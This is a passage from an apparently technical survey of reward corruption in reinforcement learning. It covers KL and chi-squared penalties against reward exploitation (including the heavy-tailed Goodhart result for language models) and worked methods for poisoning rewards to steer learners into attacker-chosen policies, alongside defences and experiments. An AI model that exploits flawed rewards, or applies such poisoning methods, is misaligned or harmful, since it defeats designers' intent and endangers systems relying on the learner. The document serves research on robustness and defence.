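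*On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) treats the problem more generally by adding an arbitrary error matrix to every update of K. The aim is to find a limit on these matrices, together with a radius and a step size, under which the search still converges to a chosen accuracy. False costs are one possible source of such errors, because they affect the estimated gradient.

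The designer may not be able to choose the radius that best suppresses corruption. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Policy Optimization via Zeroth-Order Estimation* (2025) notes that every perturbed controller must also keep the system stable. If stability limits the radius to 0.01 in the earlier example, the corruption term alone is 10 × 0.001/0.01 = 1, five times the total error at the best radius.

### What averaging costs, and smoothing that keeps false minima

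Averaging can move the optimum even when the costs are correct. For convex functions, *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) bounds the resulting loss by βλ²d/2, where λ is the standard deviation of a Gaussian perturbation in each coordinate. With β = 1 and λ = 0.01, which corresponds to a radius of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the loss is at most 0.005. For non-convex functions, averaging can erase a narrow true optimum as completely as a narrow false one. For example, if a robot has to drive through a gap barely wider than itself, almost every perturbed policy may hit the wall.

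Some smoothing methods avoid this loss, but they also keep the false dips. *Adaptive Smoothing Path Integral Control* (Thalmeier, Totaro et al., 2020) replaces the cost at each θ with the minimum, over all parameters θ′, of the cost at θ′ plus a penalty for the distance from θ to θ′. This smoothing leaves the global minimum in place, and it sped up training on a pendulum, a two-link arm called the acrobot, and a simulated two-legged walker. But if the global minimum of the measured cost is a narrow false dip, the smoothing widens it and makes it easier to find.

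### A KL penalty

The third restraint keeps the learner close to a reference policy π₀, such as one copied from competent people. The usual penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀ to the learned policy. Thalmeier and colleagues give the exact optimum for whole runs of a controlled system, and for a one-step problem it becomes

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( −c̃(a)/τ )

An error of at most δ changes each exponential, and the sum that normalises the probabilities, by a factor between exp(−δ/τ) and exp(δ/τ). Corruption therefore changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most exp(2δ/τ). With δ = 0.05, this factor is e, about 2.7, when τ = 0.1, and e¹⁰, about 22,000, when τ = 0.01. If the learner would choose an action once in 100,000 times on the true costs, corruption can raise that to at most once in 37,000 under the stronger penalty (τ = 0.1), but to about once in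 five under the weaker one (τ = 0.01).

The factor limits the change in behaviour regardless of the quality of the reference policy, but how well the final policy performs still depends on that quality. Suppose the warehouse robot's reference policy takes the tight turn 1% of the time, and the faulty gauge makes that turn look better by 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the trained robot takes it 2.7% of the time, and with τ = 0.01, 99.6% of the time.

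If the reference policy is bad, the same penalty also hinders learning from correct readings. Suppose the reference policy turns wide only 1% of the time. With τ = 0.1 and a perfect gauge, the robot still turns tight 83% of the time and loses an average of 0.25 per turn. In general, a KL penalty can cause a loss of up to τ·log(1/π₀(a*)) even with correct costs, where a* is the best action. If π₀ chooses a* once in 1,000 times, this bound is 0.69 for τ = 0.1 and 0.069 for τ = 0.01.

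### When the errors have heavy tails

A policy that stays close to the reference policy in KL divergence cannot exploit bounded reward errors much. If the errors are at most δ in magnitude and the divergence is D, then by Pinsker's inequality the average error under the learned policy differs from that under the reference by at most δ√(2D). A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.14δ. If the errors are unbounded, D alone does not limit the difference.

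In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the measured reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, policies can have an arbitrarily high average measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

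The construction raises the probability of extreme rewards very slightly. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, for t of at least 1. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸ and average 1.5 million. A policy that raises their probability to 10⁻⁵ gains 15 in average measured reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the penalty multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the old one, and that logarithm is about 30. A higher threshold gives the same gain for an even smaller divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least about 7.6.

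If the true reward has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy also barely improves on its true reward. The suboptimality gap then stays about the same as the reference policy's, while the measured reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each answer is a sequence of choices and the reward depends only on the finished text.

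The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, measured reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. But when training holds the divergence at a set value, making rare errors more extreme raises the measured reward without increasing the divergence, and they expect the true reward to end up near that of the reference policy. They support this expectation with a toy model, not a proof.

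Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. If X is independent of V, the weight exp(U/τ) splits into exp(V/τ) times exp(X/τ). If the average of exp(X/τ) is finite, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the learned policy has the same distribution of V as it would with a perfect reward. If X has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

Independence is the weak point. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside it the error is normal with standard deviation 2. The errors are unbiased at every value of V and have light tails. But the highest measured rewards come almost entirely from answers with V between −1 and 1, because only those have errors. Selecting for ever higher measured reward therefore pushes V towards 1 and no further.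 (Their paper gives the limit as 0, but within that range a higher V makes a high total more likely.)

They also examined the tails of the score distributions of two reward models for language-model answers. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens showed no clear sign of a heavy tail. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they searched directly for strings with high scores. A policy that output the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is evidence against an exploit in those models that gains a lot of reward for a small KL divergence, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

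A reward with a fixed range cannot have heavy tails. A verifier that gives 0 or 1, for example, can never be wrong by more than 1. However, with δ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the factor exp(2δ/τ) is about 500 million, so a learner can still exploit the verifier's errors thoroughly. Clipping a reward also has a drawback if the true reward has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses once its designer has clipped the profits.

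### A chi-squared penalty

A different measure of distance can make rare extremes expensive. Write d₀ for the visitation distribution of the reference policy over state-action pairs and d for that of the learned policy. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (d − d₀)² / d₀

The exploitation inequality depends on how far errors differ along two policies, and this divergence bounds that difference. Write the change in average error, Σ (d − d₀)·e, as a sum of products:

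Σ [ (d − d₀)/√d₀ ] · [ √d₀ · e ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. The first square root is √χ². Subtracting a constant from e does not change the left-hand side, so we can subtract the mean error under the reference policy, which makes the second square root the standard deviation s of the errors under that policy. The average error therefore changes by at most s√χ² per step, or s√χ²/(1−γ) over the long run.

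In the heavy-tailed example, raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ gives χ² ≈ (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁸, although the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The errors there have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so no policy can gain 15 from them with χ² below about 300. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the gain from heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite. If the chance of an error exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and a policy could again gain any amount with arbitrarily small χ².

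Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same argument without assuming a limit on the errors. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation k over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Measure each policy's gain in average reward over the reference in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/k) · [ measured gain − √( (1 − k²)·χ² ) ]

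With k = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a measured gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375, while a measured gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the policy is at most 0.125 worse than the reference policy. A positive guaranteed gain also reduces the upper bound on the suboptimality gap, which is the reference policy's gap minus the guaranteed gain.

A penalty based on the inequality would subtract λ√χ² from the measured reward, with λ equal to the standard deviation of the measured reward times √(1 − k²). If the reward is correct, k is 1 and the penalty disappears. But a designer who does not know the true reward cannot calculate k, and too large a λ can prevent all learning. For example, if the robot whose reference policy turns wide 1% of the time has a perfect gauge, its gain from more wide turns is always 0.03 times √χ². It then stays at the reference policy if λ is above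 0.03 and switches entirely to wide turns if λ is below 0.03.

For a robot that starts out turning wide 99% of the time, the same calculation shows that any λ above 0.01 stops it from exploiting the faulty gauge. A weight of 0.02 would therefore give the right result in both cases. A range of weights works for both because the true difference between the turns, 0.3, is larger than the false one, 0.1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a range does not always exist. For any k between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves both the true and the measured reward, but no policy scores better than the reference, even with the recommended λ from their theorem.

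A penalty that makes it hard for the policy to reach errors on rare actions also makes it hard to reach good actions that are rare. The resulting loss in performance differs most clearly between the KL and chi-squared penalties when the reference policy π₀ rarely chooses the best action a*. With correct rewards, this loss is at most τ·log(1/π₀(a*)) for the KL penalty and λ√(1/π₀(a*) − 1) for the chi-squared penalty. If π₀ chooses a* once in a million times, these bounds are about 14τ and 1,000λ.

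### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

In a one-step problem, a policy controls only the choice of action, but over many steps, a small change in action probabilities can take a learner to very different states. Suppose the robot can leave the main floor for a bay with no exit, and the reference policy does so with probability 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.99, it spends 9% of its discounted time in the bay. A policy that leaves with probability 0.1 spends 91% there. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action choices is only 0.034 per step, because the robot has no choices to make once it is in the bay. However, the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states they visit is about 8.

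Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared. For each penalty, there is a problem where a policy scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty is subtracted but has a lower true reward. Penalising visited states is harder to implement, because a learner cannot directly calculate how often it visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the learned policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio d/d₀.

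They tested the penalties in simulations with deliberately incomplete rewards. The traffic reward was average speed instead of total commuting time, the pandemic reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose reward prioritised the price of insulin over the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
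|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| False reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| False reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| False reward, chi-squared penalty on visited state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse, but on two of the three tasks the KL penalty on actions left the policy little better than the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty on visited state-action pairs achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but little of it in the pandemic task. A KL penalty on visited states did slightly better in that task, with a true reward of −10.24, but this was still far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. For each type of penalty, these results use the weight that gave the highest true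 reward. A designer who has only the false reward cannot choose the weight this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

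## Attacks built to steer the learned policy

The bound 2δ/(1−γ) is the most loss that any error of a given size can cause. The loss caused by the false costs in a constructed attack is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded.

### The smallest change that works

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy π†, which picks one action in each state. The attacker's problem is to

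minimise ‖c̃ − c‖ subject to Q̃†(s,a) ≥ Q̃†(s,π†(s)) + m

for every state s and every action a other than π†(s). Here Q̃†(s,a) is the long-run false cost of taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards. The margin m makes the target win clearly enough to survive the learner's estimation errors. Because the target policy is fixed, these long-run costs are linear in c̃. The constraints are therefore linear, and the problem is convex whichever norm measures the change.

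We can treat each of the warehouse robot's turns as a one-step episode, with true costs of 0.4 for the wide turn and 0.7 for the tight one. To make the tight turn look better by m, the attacker must shift the difference between the two costs by 0.3 + m. The smallest change in the uniform norm splits this shift equally, raising the wide turn's cost and lowering the tight turn's by (0.3 + m)/2 each. As m approaches zero, the size of the change, δ, approaches 0.15, half the true difference in cost. The robot loses 0.3 each time it takes the tight turn, which in this limit equals 2δ, the upper bound for one-step problems.

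The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of the change. If the measure is the sum of the changes, any split that adds up to 0.3 + m is equally good. If it is the number of altered entries, changing one turn's cost is enough, as the faulty gauge did.

A similar method works over many steps. The attacker lowers the cost of the target action by δ in every state and raises the cost of every other action by δ. A single deviation from the target then looks 2δ worse than before, because later steps follow the target either way and the changes to their costs cancel. The attack succeeds if 2δ is at least m plus the largest reduction in true cost that a single deviation offers. A smaller attack may exist, because the attacker could also change how attractive the later states look.

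A batch learner trains on a fixed record of past behaviour, so the attacker can choose all its edits to the record by solving one optimization problem. If the learner estimates each action's reward by averaging its recorded rewards, the estimates are linear in those rewards and the problem stays convex. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which such an attack forced the learner into the target policy with only small changes to the record.

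The total change needed to shift an action's average reward depends on how often the action appears in the record. Suppose the record contains 900 wide turns and 100 tight ones. Raising the average for wide turns by 0.3 takes a total change of 270, but lowering the average for tight turns by 0.3 takes only 30. An attacker can therefore promote a rare action with a small total change to its rewards.

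### A region where the attacker must fail

Huang and Zhu study the same problem for Q-learning with false costs that stay the same throughout training. Let V†(s) be the long-run false cost of following the target from state s. They prove that Q-learning converges to the target policy exactly when

c̃(s,a) > V†(s) − γ E[V†(s′)]

for every action a other than the target's, where s′ is the state that a leads to. An attacker who can set every cost freely can always satisfy this, and so can install any policy.

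Limiting how much an attacker can change the costs can make some target policies unreachable. Let D be the distance from the true optimal Q-values to the nearest Q-values that favour the target policy, measured as the largest difference in any single entry. Changing each cost by at most δ moves each optimal Q-value by at most δ/(1−γ), so any attack with δ below (1−γ)D fails. Huang and Zhu call the set of false costs within this bound the robust region.

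Their example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve the learner can open or shut. When the reservoir is full, shutting the valve costs 30 per step because of the risk of overflow, while opening it earns 5 from electricity. The attacker wants the valve shut at the full level and the optimal action at the other two. With γ = 0.8, D is 17.66, so no attack can succeed if every false cost is within 3.53 of the true one.

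The real threshold is five times higher. A full reservoir with the valve shut stays full, so the target policy's true long-run cost from there is 30 × 5 = 150, while the optimal policy's is −26.6. Errors of at most δ can change each figure by at most 5δ, so closing the gap of 176.6 requires a δ of at least 17.66. A slightly larger δ is enough if the attacker lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the full level and raises every other cost. The resulting loss of 176.6 equals the ceiling of 2δ/(1−γ), so the attack reaches that ceiling in a problem with several states.

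An attacker can change the learner's action in one state without falsifying the costs in that state. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to open the valve even when the water is low, which would leave the reservoir empty. Huang and Zhu show that falsifying the costs at the two higher levels is enough, whatever the true costs are at the low level. Shutting the valve lets the water rise, so if the falsified costs are high enough, the learner will open the valve to avoid reaching the higher levels. An operator who checks only the costs reported at the low level would find them all correct.

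Much of this applies to gradient methods too, because the condition depends on which policy is optimal for the false costs, not on how the learner finds it. Exact tabular NPG also converges to that policy, and the robust region protects it in the same way once it has converged. The region does not protect a learner that stops early or whose model cannot represent the Q-values. Many gradient methods also estimate values by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Huang and Zhu show that, for linear value estimates under a fixed policy, the error an attack adds is at most a constant times the attack's size.

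### Small falsifications and a vehicle in the wrong place

In linear-quadratic control, the policy can take the form u = Kx + k, where x is the state, u is the action, K is a matrix and k is a constant offset. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, consider an attacker who changes the coefficients of the quadratic cost. They prove that when these changes are small, the optimal K and k change at most in proportion to them. The constant of proportionality depends on the system and is larger when the controlled system is slow to settle.

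Some policies are out of the attacker's reach altogether. Take a position x that becomes x + u at the next step, with a cost of Dx² + Eu², where D is not negative and E is positive. If P is the coefficient of x² in the optimal long-run cost, the optimal action is

u = −γP/(E + γP) · x

The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so an optimal controller moves the state only part of the way to zero at each step. The controller u = −1.5x overshoots zero every time, so no cost of this form makes it optimal, even though it is stable and halves the distance to zero at each step. Huang and Zhu give necessary and sufficient conditions for the general case, which an attacker can check before trying. A learner with a table of costs lacks this protection because its costs can take any shape.

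Their simulated vehicle moves in three dimensions and should come to rest at the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop at the dangerous position (1, 0, −1). The learner estimates the dynamics and the costs from 400 recorded steps, then computes its policy. The attacker sees only this record and finds the false costs by solving a convex problem. The poisoning left the learner's K unchanged but moved its offset from almost zero to about (0.58, −0.04, −0.53), close to the attacker's target of (0.53, 0, −0.53). Huang and Zhu note that Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear-quadratic learner, but by solving a substitute problem that could give a suboptimal attack.

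The Euclidean norm of the falsification was 2.296% of the norm of the cost record. This percentage is not the share of entries that the attacker changed. Over 400 steps, the root-mean-square cost was about 4.8 and the root-mean-square change about 0.11. Yet the vehicle incurs a true cost of 2 per step at the dangerous position, apart from noise, compared with 0 at the origin.

This is consistent with the proportional bound because the policy changed only moderately. The discount factor also helps the attacker by reducing the weight of later steps, when the vehicle nears its destination. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but under the learned feedback the vehicle needs about 22 steps to cover half the distance to its resting point. Steps that late have a weight of about 0.1 or less. Starting from the origin, the discounted loss from going to the wrong place is therefore only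 about 3.1, and by the usual ceiling, errors of around 0.16 per step could be enough to hide it.

Huang and Zhu also attacked a learner that updated its policy while controlling the vehicle. The learner received false costs computed from the same kind of altered quadratic function and ended near the same target after about twenty policy updates.

### Paying only for deviations

During training, an attacker can save effort by reacting to what the learner does. Suppose the attacker reports the true cost of every tight turn, 0.7, but reports the cost of each wide turn as 0.8 instead of 0.4. The attacker then has to falsify a cost only when the robot turns wide, and the false costs make wide turns rarer.

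If the NPG learner makes 100 turns per update with a step size of 0.1 and starts from even odds, each update divides the odds of a wide turn by e^0.01. The robot makes only about 7,000 wide turns however long it trains, so the total alteration levels off at about 2,800. Reporting wide turns as 1 instead of 0.8 alters each reading more but halves the total to about 1,400, because the robot abandons wide turns three times as fast. Meanwhile, the robot loses 0.3 on nearly every turn for as long as it runs.

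Forced exploration increases the total corruption the attack requires. If the robot decides one turn in a hundred by tossing a coin, it turns wide at least once in 200 turns on average, and the attacker must falsify each of those readings. Changing each one by 0.4 adds up to about 2,000 for every million turns, and the total keeps growing as long as the robot keeps exploring. The coin tosses also reduce the robot's reward when there is no attack, since half of them choose the worse turn.

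The attack on wide turns requires knowing the robot's action and roughly how the true costs compare. Huang and Zhu sort attackers by what they know. An omniscient attacker knows the transition probabilities and every true cost. A peer attacker sees only what the learner sees, an ignorant attacker sees only past costs, and a blind attacker sees nothing. Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu (2020) study adaptive attacks on rewards, which require the attacker to observe the learner as well as the environment.

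An attacker can steer a policy-gradient learner without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In the basic estimate from sampled runs, changing the reward at step t by x changes one run's gradient by γᵗx times the sum of the score vectors up to that step. To push the parameters in a direction v, the attacker over-reports the reward when v has a positive inner product with that sum and under-reports it when the product is negative. The attacker needs only the current policy parameters and the recorded states and actions. For the robot, this rule raises the reported reward for tight turns and lowers it for wide ones, and it reverses the average update once δ exceeds 0.15, whatever the current odds. In longer problems, the best false rewards for one batch may not be the best for training as a whole, since each update changes what the learner does next. Sun, Huo and Huang (2021)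 developed an attack on policy-gradient learners for unknown dynamics.

An attacker can also change the environment without tampering with the readings. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies this threat. For example, someone could put obstacles in the path of the wide turn during training, so that its true cost becomes 0.8. Every reading is then correct, so testing the gauge would not reveal the attack. To plan such a change over many steps, the attacker has to know how it will affect long-run costs.

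### When a problem resists an undefended learner

In some problems but not others, an attacker can steer the learner and then stop altering rewards once it complies. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for whether a problem allows such an attack. They study linear decision processes with T episodes of fixed length H, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in features φ(s,a). The reward at step h is φ(s,a)·θₕ, where θₕ is a vector with d entries.

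The definition of success covers no-regret learners, whose average regret per episode tends to zero. A problem is attackable for a given target policy if, for every such learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total alteration also becomes negligible relative to T. To follow the target, the learner must take the target action in every state that the target policy visits.

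The test looks for false reward vectors θ†ₕ that give the target the largest possible margin ε, subject to three constraints:

- In every state the target visits, the target action's false Q-value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- The false reward for each target action equals the true one: φ(s,π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s,π†(s))·θₕ.
- Each θ†ₕ has a norm of at most √d.

This is a convex problem, and the target is attackable if and only if the best margin ε* is positive. The second constraint matters most because the learner will take the target actions in nearly every episode, so even a small constant change to their rewards would add up in proportion to T.

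If ε* is positive, the attack uses the false rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy. Each deviation appears at least ε* worse than following the target, so the number of deviations is at most the learner's regret divided by ε*. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so the total change the attacker makes to the rewards does too.

In the warehouse robot example, how easily an attacker can make the learner prefer the tight turn depends on the learner's features. The reward is 1 minus the cost, which gives 0.6 for a wide turn and 0.3 for a tight one. If each turn has its own feature, the attacker can lower the wide turn's reward without affecting the tight turn's. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, the tight turn's margin over the wide turn can reach 0.3. If instead the learner has a single feature, equal to 1 for the wide turn and 0.5 for the tight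 one, then θ = 0.6. Keeping the tight turn's reward at 0.3 fixes θ at 0.6, and so fixes the wide turn's reward at 0.6 too. The margin is then −0.3, and the target is not attackable. The attacker could make the tight turn look better only by pushing θ below zero, which means falsifying the reward of every tight turn by more than 0.3 throughout training.

Shared features protect the learner here because correct readings of one action reveal the value of another. In the corrupted-fraction model, shared features instead let a few false returns in rare situations spoil the estimates for common ones. Whether they help therefore depends on which readings the attacker can falsify.

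Attacks on tables can also fail if the size of each alteration is limited. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect their test to the 2020 paper by Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu, in which an attack on a table of rewards becomes feasible only when the alterations exceed a critical size. In the robot example, an attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.2 can still make the robot learn the tight turn by falsifying the readings for both turns, but has to keep doing so on nearly every turn. If the attacker leaves the tight turn's readings correct, the changes to the other turn's readings must be larger than 0.3.

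The proof that a negative margin protects the learner uses one undefended algorithm, LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for unfamiliar features, so it keeps testing actions it is unsure about. Suppose an attack succeeded while corrupting hardly any rewards. The learner would then have followed the target in almost every episode, so its estimates for the target's features would be nearly correct. If the target still looked best, those estimates would provide reward vectors with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the negative margin. The result shows that a learner can sometimes be robust without a special defence, but the proof does not cover all learners, such as a policy-gradient learner that stops exploring.

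Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe a two-stage attack for an attacker who does not know the environment. In the first stage, the attacker steers the learner towards the target while estimating how the environment behaves. In the second, the attacker penalises only deviations. If the first stage lasts about √T of the T episodes, the total alteration grows as T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million episodes, ignoring other factors. The guarantee covers a particular type of optimistic, model-based learner and requires both stages to pass a test on the data collected. If a test fails, a different attack might still work.

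They then tried the criterion on three simulated control tasks whose true dynamics are not linear in any known features. They used a deep reinforcement-learning method called CTRL to learn linear features for each task, then applied the criterion to class each learned version as vulnerable or robust. The same task could fall into either class because the learned features varied between runs. Each task had 100 versions in each class, and training lasted up to 20,000 episodes.

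| Task | Attacker's target | Classed vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Classed robust: learner did not adopt the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold still at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

A second measure was whether the attacker's total alteration levelled off. It levelled off in all the vulnerable versions and kept growing in 92% to 95% of the robust ones. The criterion therefore predicts well, but up to 12% of the versions it classed as robust still ended with the attacker's policy. The criterion also describes the learned features more than the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment. The plotted runs used LSVI-UCB on the learned features, so they are weak evidence about a deep policy-gradient learner on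 the raw task.

### Choosing a policy when the costs may be poisoned

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) developed a worst-case defence against reward poisoning. Such a defence chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case cost across all the true costs that an attacker could have turned into the observed ones.

Suppose the robot observes a cost of 0.6 for the wide turn and 0.5 for the tight one, and any attacker is known to make the smallest change that gives the target a margin of 0.1. In the uniform or the Euclidean norm, the smallest attack moves both costs by the same amount x in opposite directions, so the true costs are 0.6 − x and 0.5 + x, with x = 0 if there was no attack. If costs lie between 0 and 1, x can be as large as 0.5, so the true cost of the tight turn could be as high as 1, while that of the wide turn is at most 0.6. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose each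 turn, x cancels and the average cost is always 0.55, which is the lowest worst case available. If the true costs are 0.4 and 0.7, tossing the coin reduces the loss per turn to 0.15, from 0.3 for always turning tight. If there was no attack, tossing the coin adds 0.05 to the average cost per turn.

The defence depends on guessing the attacker's method. If the attacker uses a margin of 0.2, the resulting costs could not have come from a smallest attack with a margin of 0.1, so a robot that expects exactly 0.1 treats them as correct and takes the tight turn. The robot could treat every margin up to some limit as suspicious, but it would then toss the coin more often when the costs are correct.

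The faulty gauge also breaks the assumption, because it lowers one reading and leaves the other alone. The robot receives readings of 0.4 and 0.3, a margin of 0.1, so it tosses the coin. Its predicted average cost is 0.35, but the true average is 0.55. That is still better than the 0.7 from always turning tight, but the guarantee is wrong by 0.2.

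## Experiments in simulated control tasks and games

Most policy-gradient learners now train neural networks, which none of the guarantees so far fully covers. Researchers can measure the lost performance directly by training a network on altered rewards in a simulator and then scoring it on the true rewards.

### Flipped rewards in one episode in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy moves the joints of a simulated body. They trained policies with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a close relative of NPG that limits how far each update can change the policy. The filtered version applied SEVER when computing each update. The attack corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of every reward and multiplying it by a constant. Zhang and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 64, kept the most damaging one for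 each learner, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

In every task, TRPO did worst at a multiplier of 64, where it failed completely. The filtered version did about as well as TRPO did without an attack. On Humanoid, the hardest task, plain TRPO also withstood multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. The filter caught more of the false data as the multiplier grew. In a demonstration with a multiplier of 100, TRPO taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards, while the filtered version still taught it to run forwards.

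If the attacker picks the episodes at random and uses multiplier k, the average observed reward for any behaviour is (0.99 − 0.01k) times the true average. This factor is 0.95 for k = 4, 0.35 for k = 64 and −0.01 for k = 100. A positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so a learner with unlimited data would lose no performance for any k below 99.

TRPO's failure at 64 would then come from noise. If a batch contains 50 episodes that each truly earn 1, a single false episode changes the total from 50 to 49 − 64 = −15, and about 40% of such batches contain at least one. At 100 the average has the wrong sign, so running backwards is the best policy for the observed rewards. But the factor is so close to zero that noise probably mattered there too.

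Zhang and colleagues take TRPO's success at small multipliers as support for their √ε theorem. This support is weak because the attack shrinks the average reward by 2% to 5% and leaves the best policy unchanged, which is far from the worst case. They also acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions, such as linear Q-values, fail in MuJoCo.

### Penalties on arbitrary actions

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) warned in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a defence able to survive a weak attack may give a false sense of security. Their example of a weak attack was reward flipping, which they applied to 1% of training steps. They tested it against three learners that improve a policy by following the gradient of a learned Q-function: DDPG, its successor TD3, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards randomness in the policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot,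 TD3 scored 3,157 under the attack and 3,502 without it, while SAC scored 3,521 under the attack and 3,496 without it. On HalfCheetah, DDPG and TD3 each lost about a fifth of their score.

This attack flipped the sign of every reward, without changing its size, until the budget ran out, which would have happened in the first 1% of training. The result therefore does not conflict with TRPO's collapse at a multiplier of 64.

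Xu and colleagues designed two other attacks that need no knowledge of the task's dynamics or the learning algorithm. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker generates a random policy before training and subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the learner's action is close to the one that policy would choose. The learner learns to avoid an arbitrary set of actions in each state, which in some states includes the right one. In a maze, avoiding the correct direction at one crossroads can keep the learner from ever reaching the exit. The "action inducing" attack instead penalises every action that is not close to the random policy's choice, so the learner learns to copy that policy. For comparison, a third attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times.

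The experiments tested these attacks on eight tasks, with ten runs per setting. The learners were two versions of deep Q-learning on four tasks with discrete actions, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four MuJoCo tasks. The table gives average scores on Hopper for different shares of corrupted steps. Each corruption had a size of 25, about six times the range of average reward per step, and total corruption was limited to 2,500 per episode.

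| Learner and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

These scores are for the best policy found at any point in training, so the final policies may have been worse.

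A corruption of 25 on 2% of steps averages 0.5 per step. If every reward had been wrong by at most 0.5, the usual bound would have limited the loss to 1 per step, or 1,000 over Hopper's longest episode of 1,000 steps. With the same total corruption, the evasion attack reduced SAC's return by more than 3,400 because it altered rewards only for selected actions. Like other attacks that penalise only deviations, it soon needs fewer false rewards. On MountainCar, the learners rarely took the penalised actions after the first few epochs.

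Corruption at random times did little harm in most cases. It changes the expected reward by the same amount at every step, and Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot mislead an efficient learner if all policies produce episodes of the same length. The proof doesn't fully apply to Hopper, where episodes end early if the robot falls, but the attack still had almost no effect on SAC there.

The damage from the evasion attack rose steeply between 0.5% and 2%. A likely reason is that a small budget runs out before the learner has abandoned the penalised actions, and the learner then trains on correct rewards. At 1%, the ten SAC runs averaged 2,220 with a spread of 1,134 (Xu and colleagues call this a variance, but its size suggests a standard deviation), so the attack probably ruined some runs and had little effect on others. The inducing attack did less damage to both learners at 2% than at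 1%, which may be chance.

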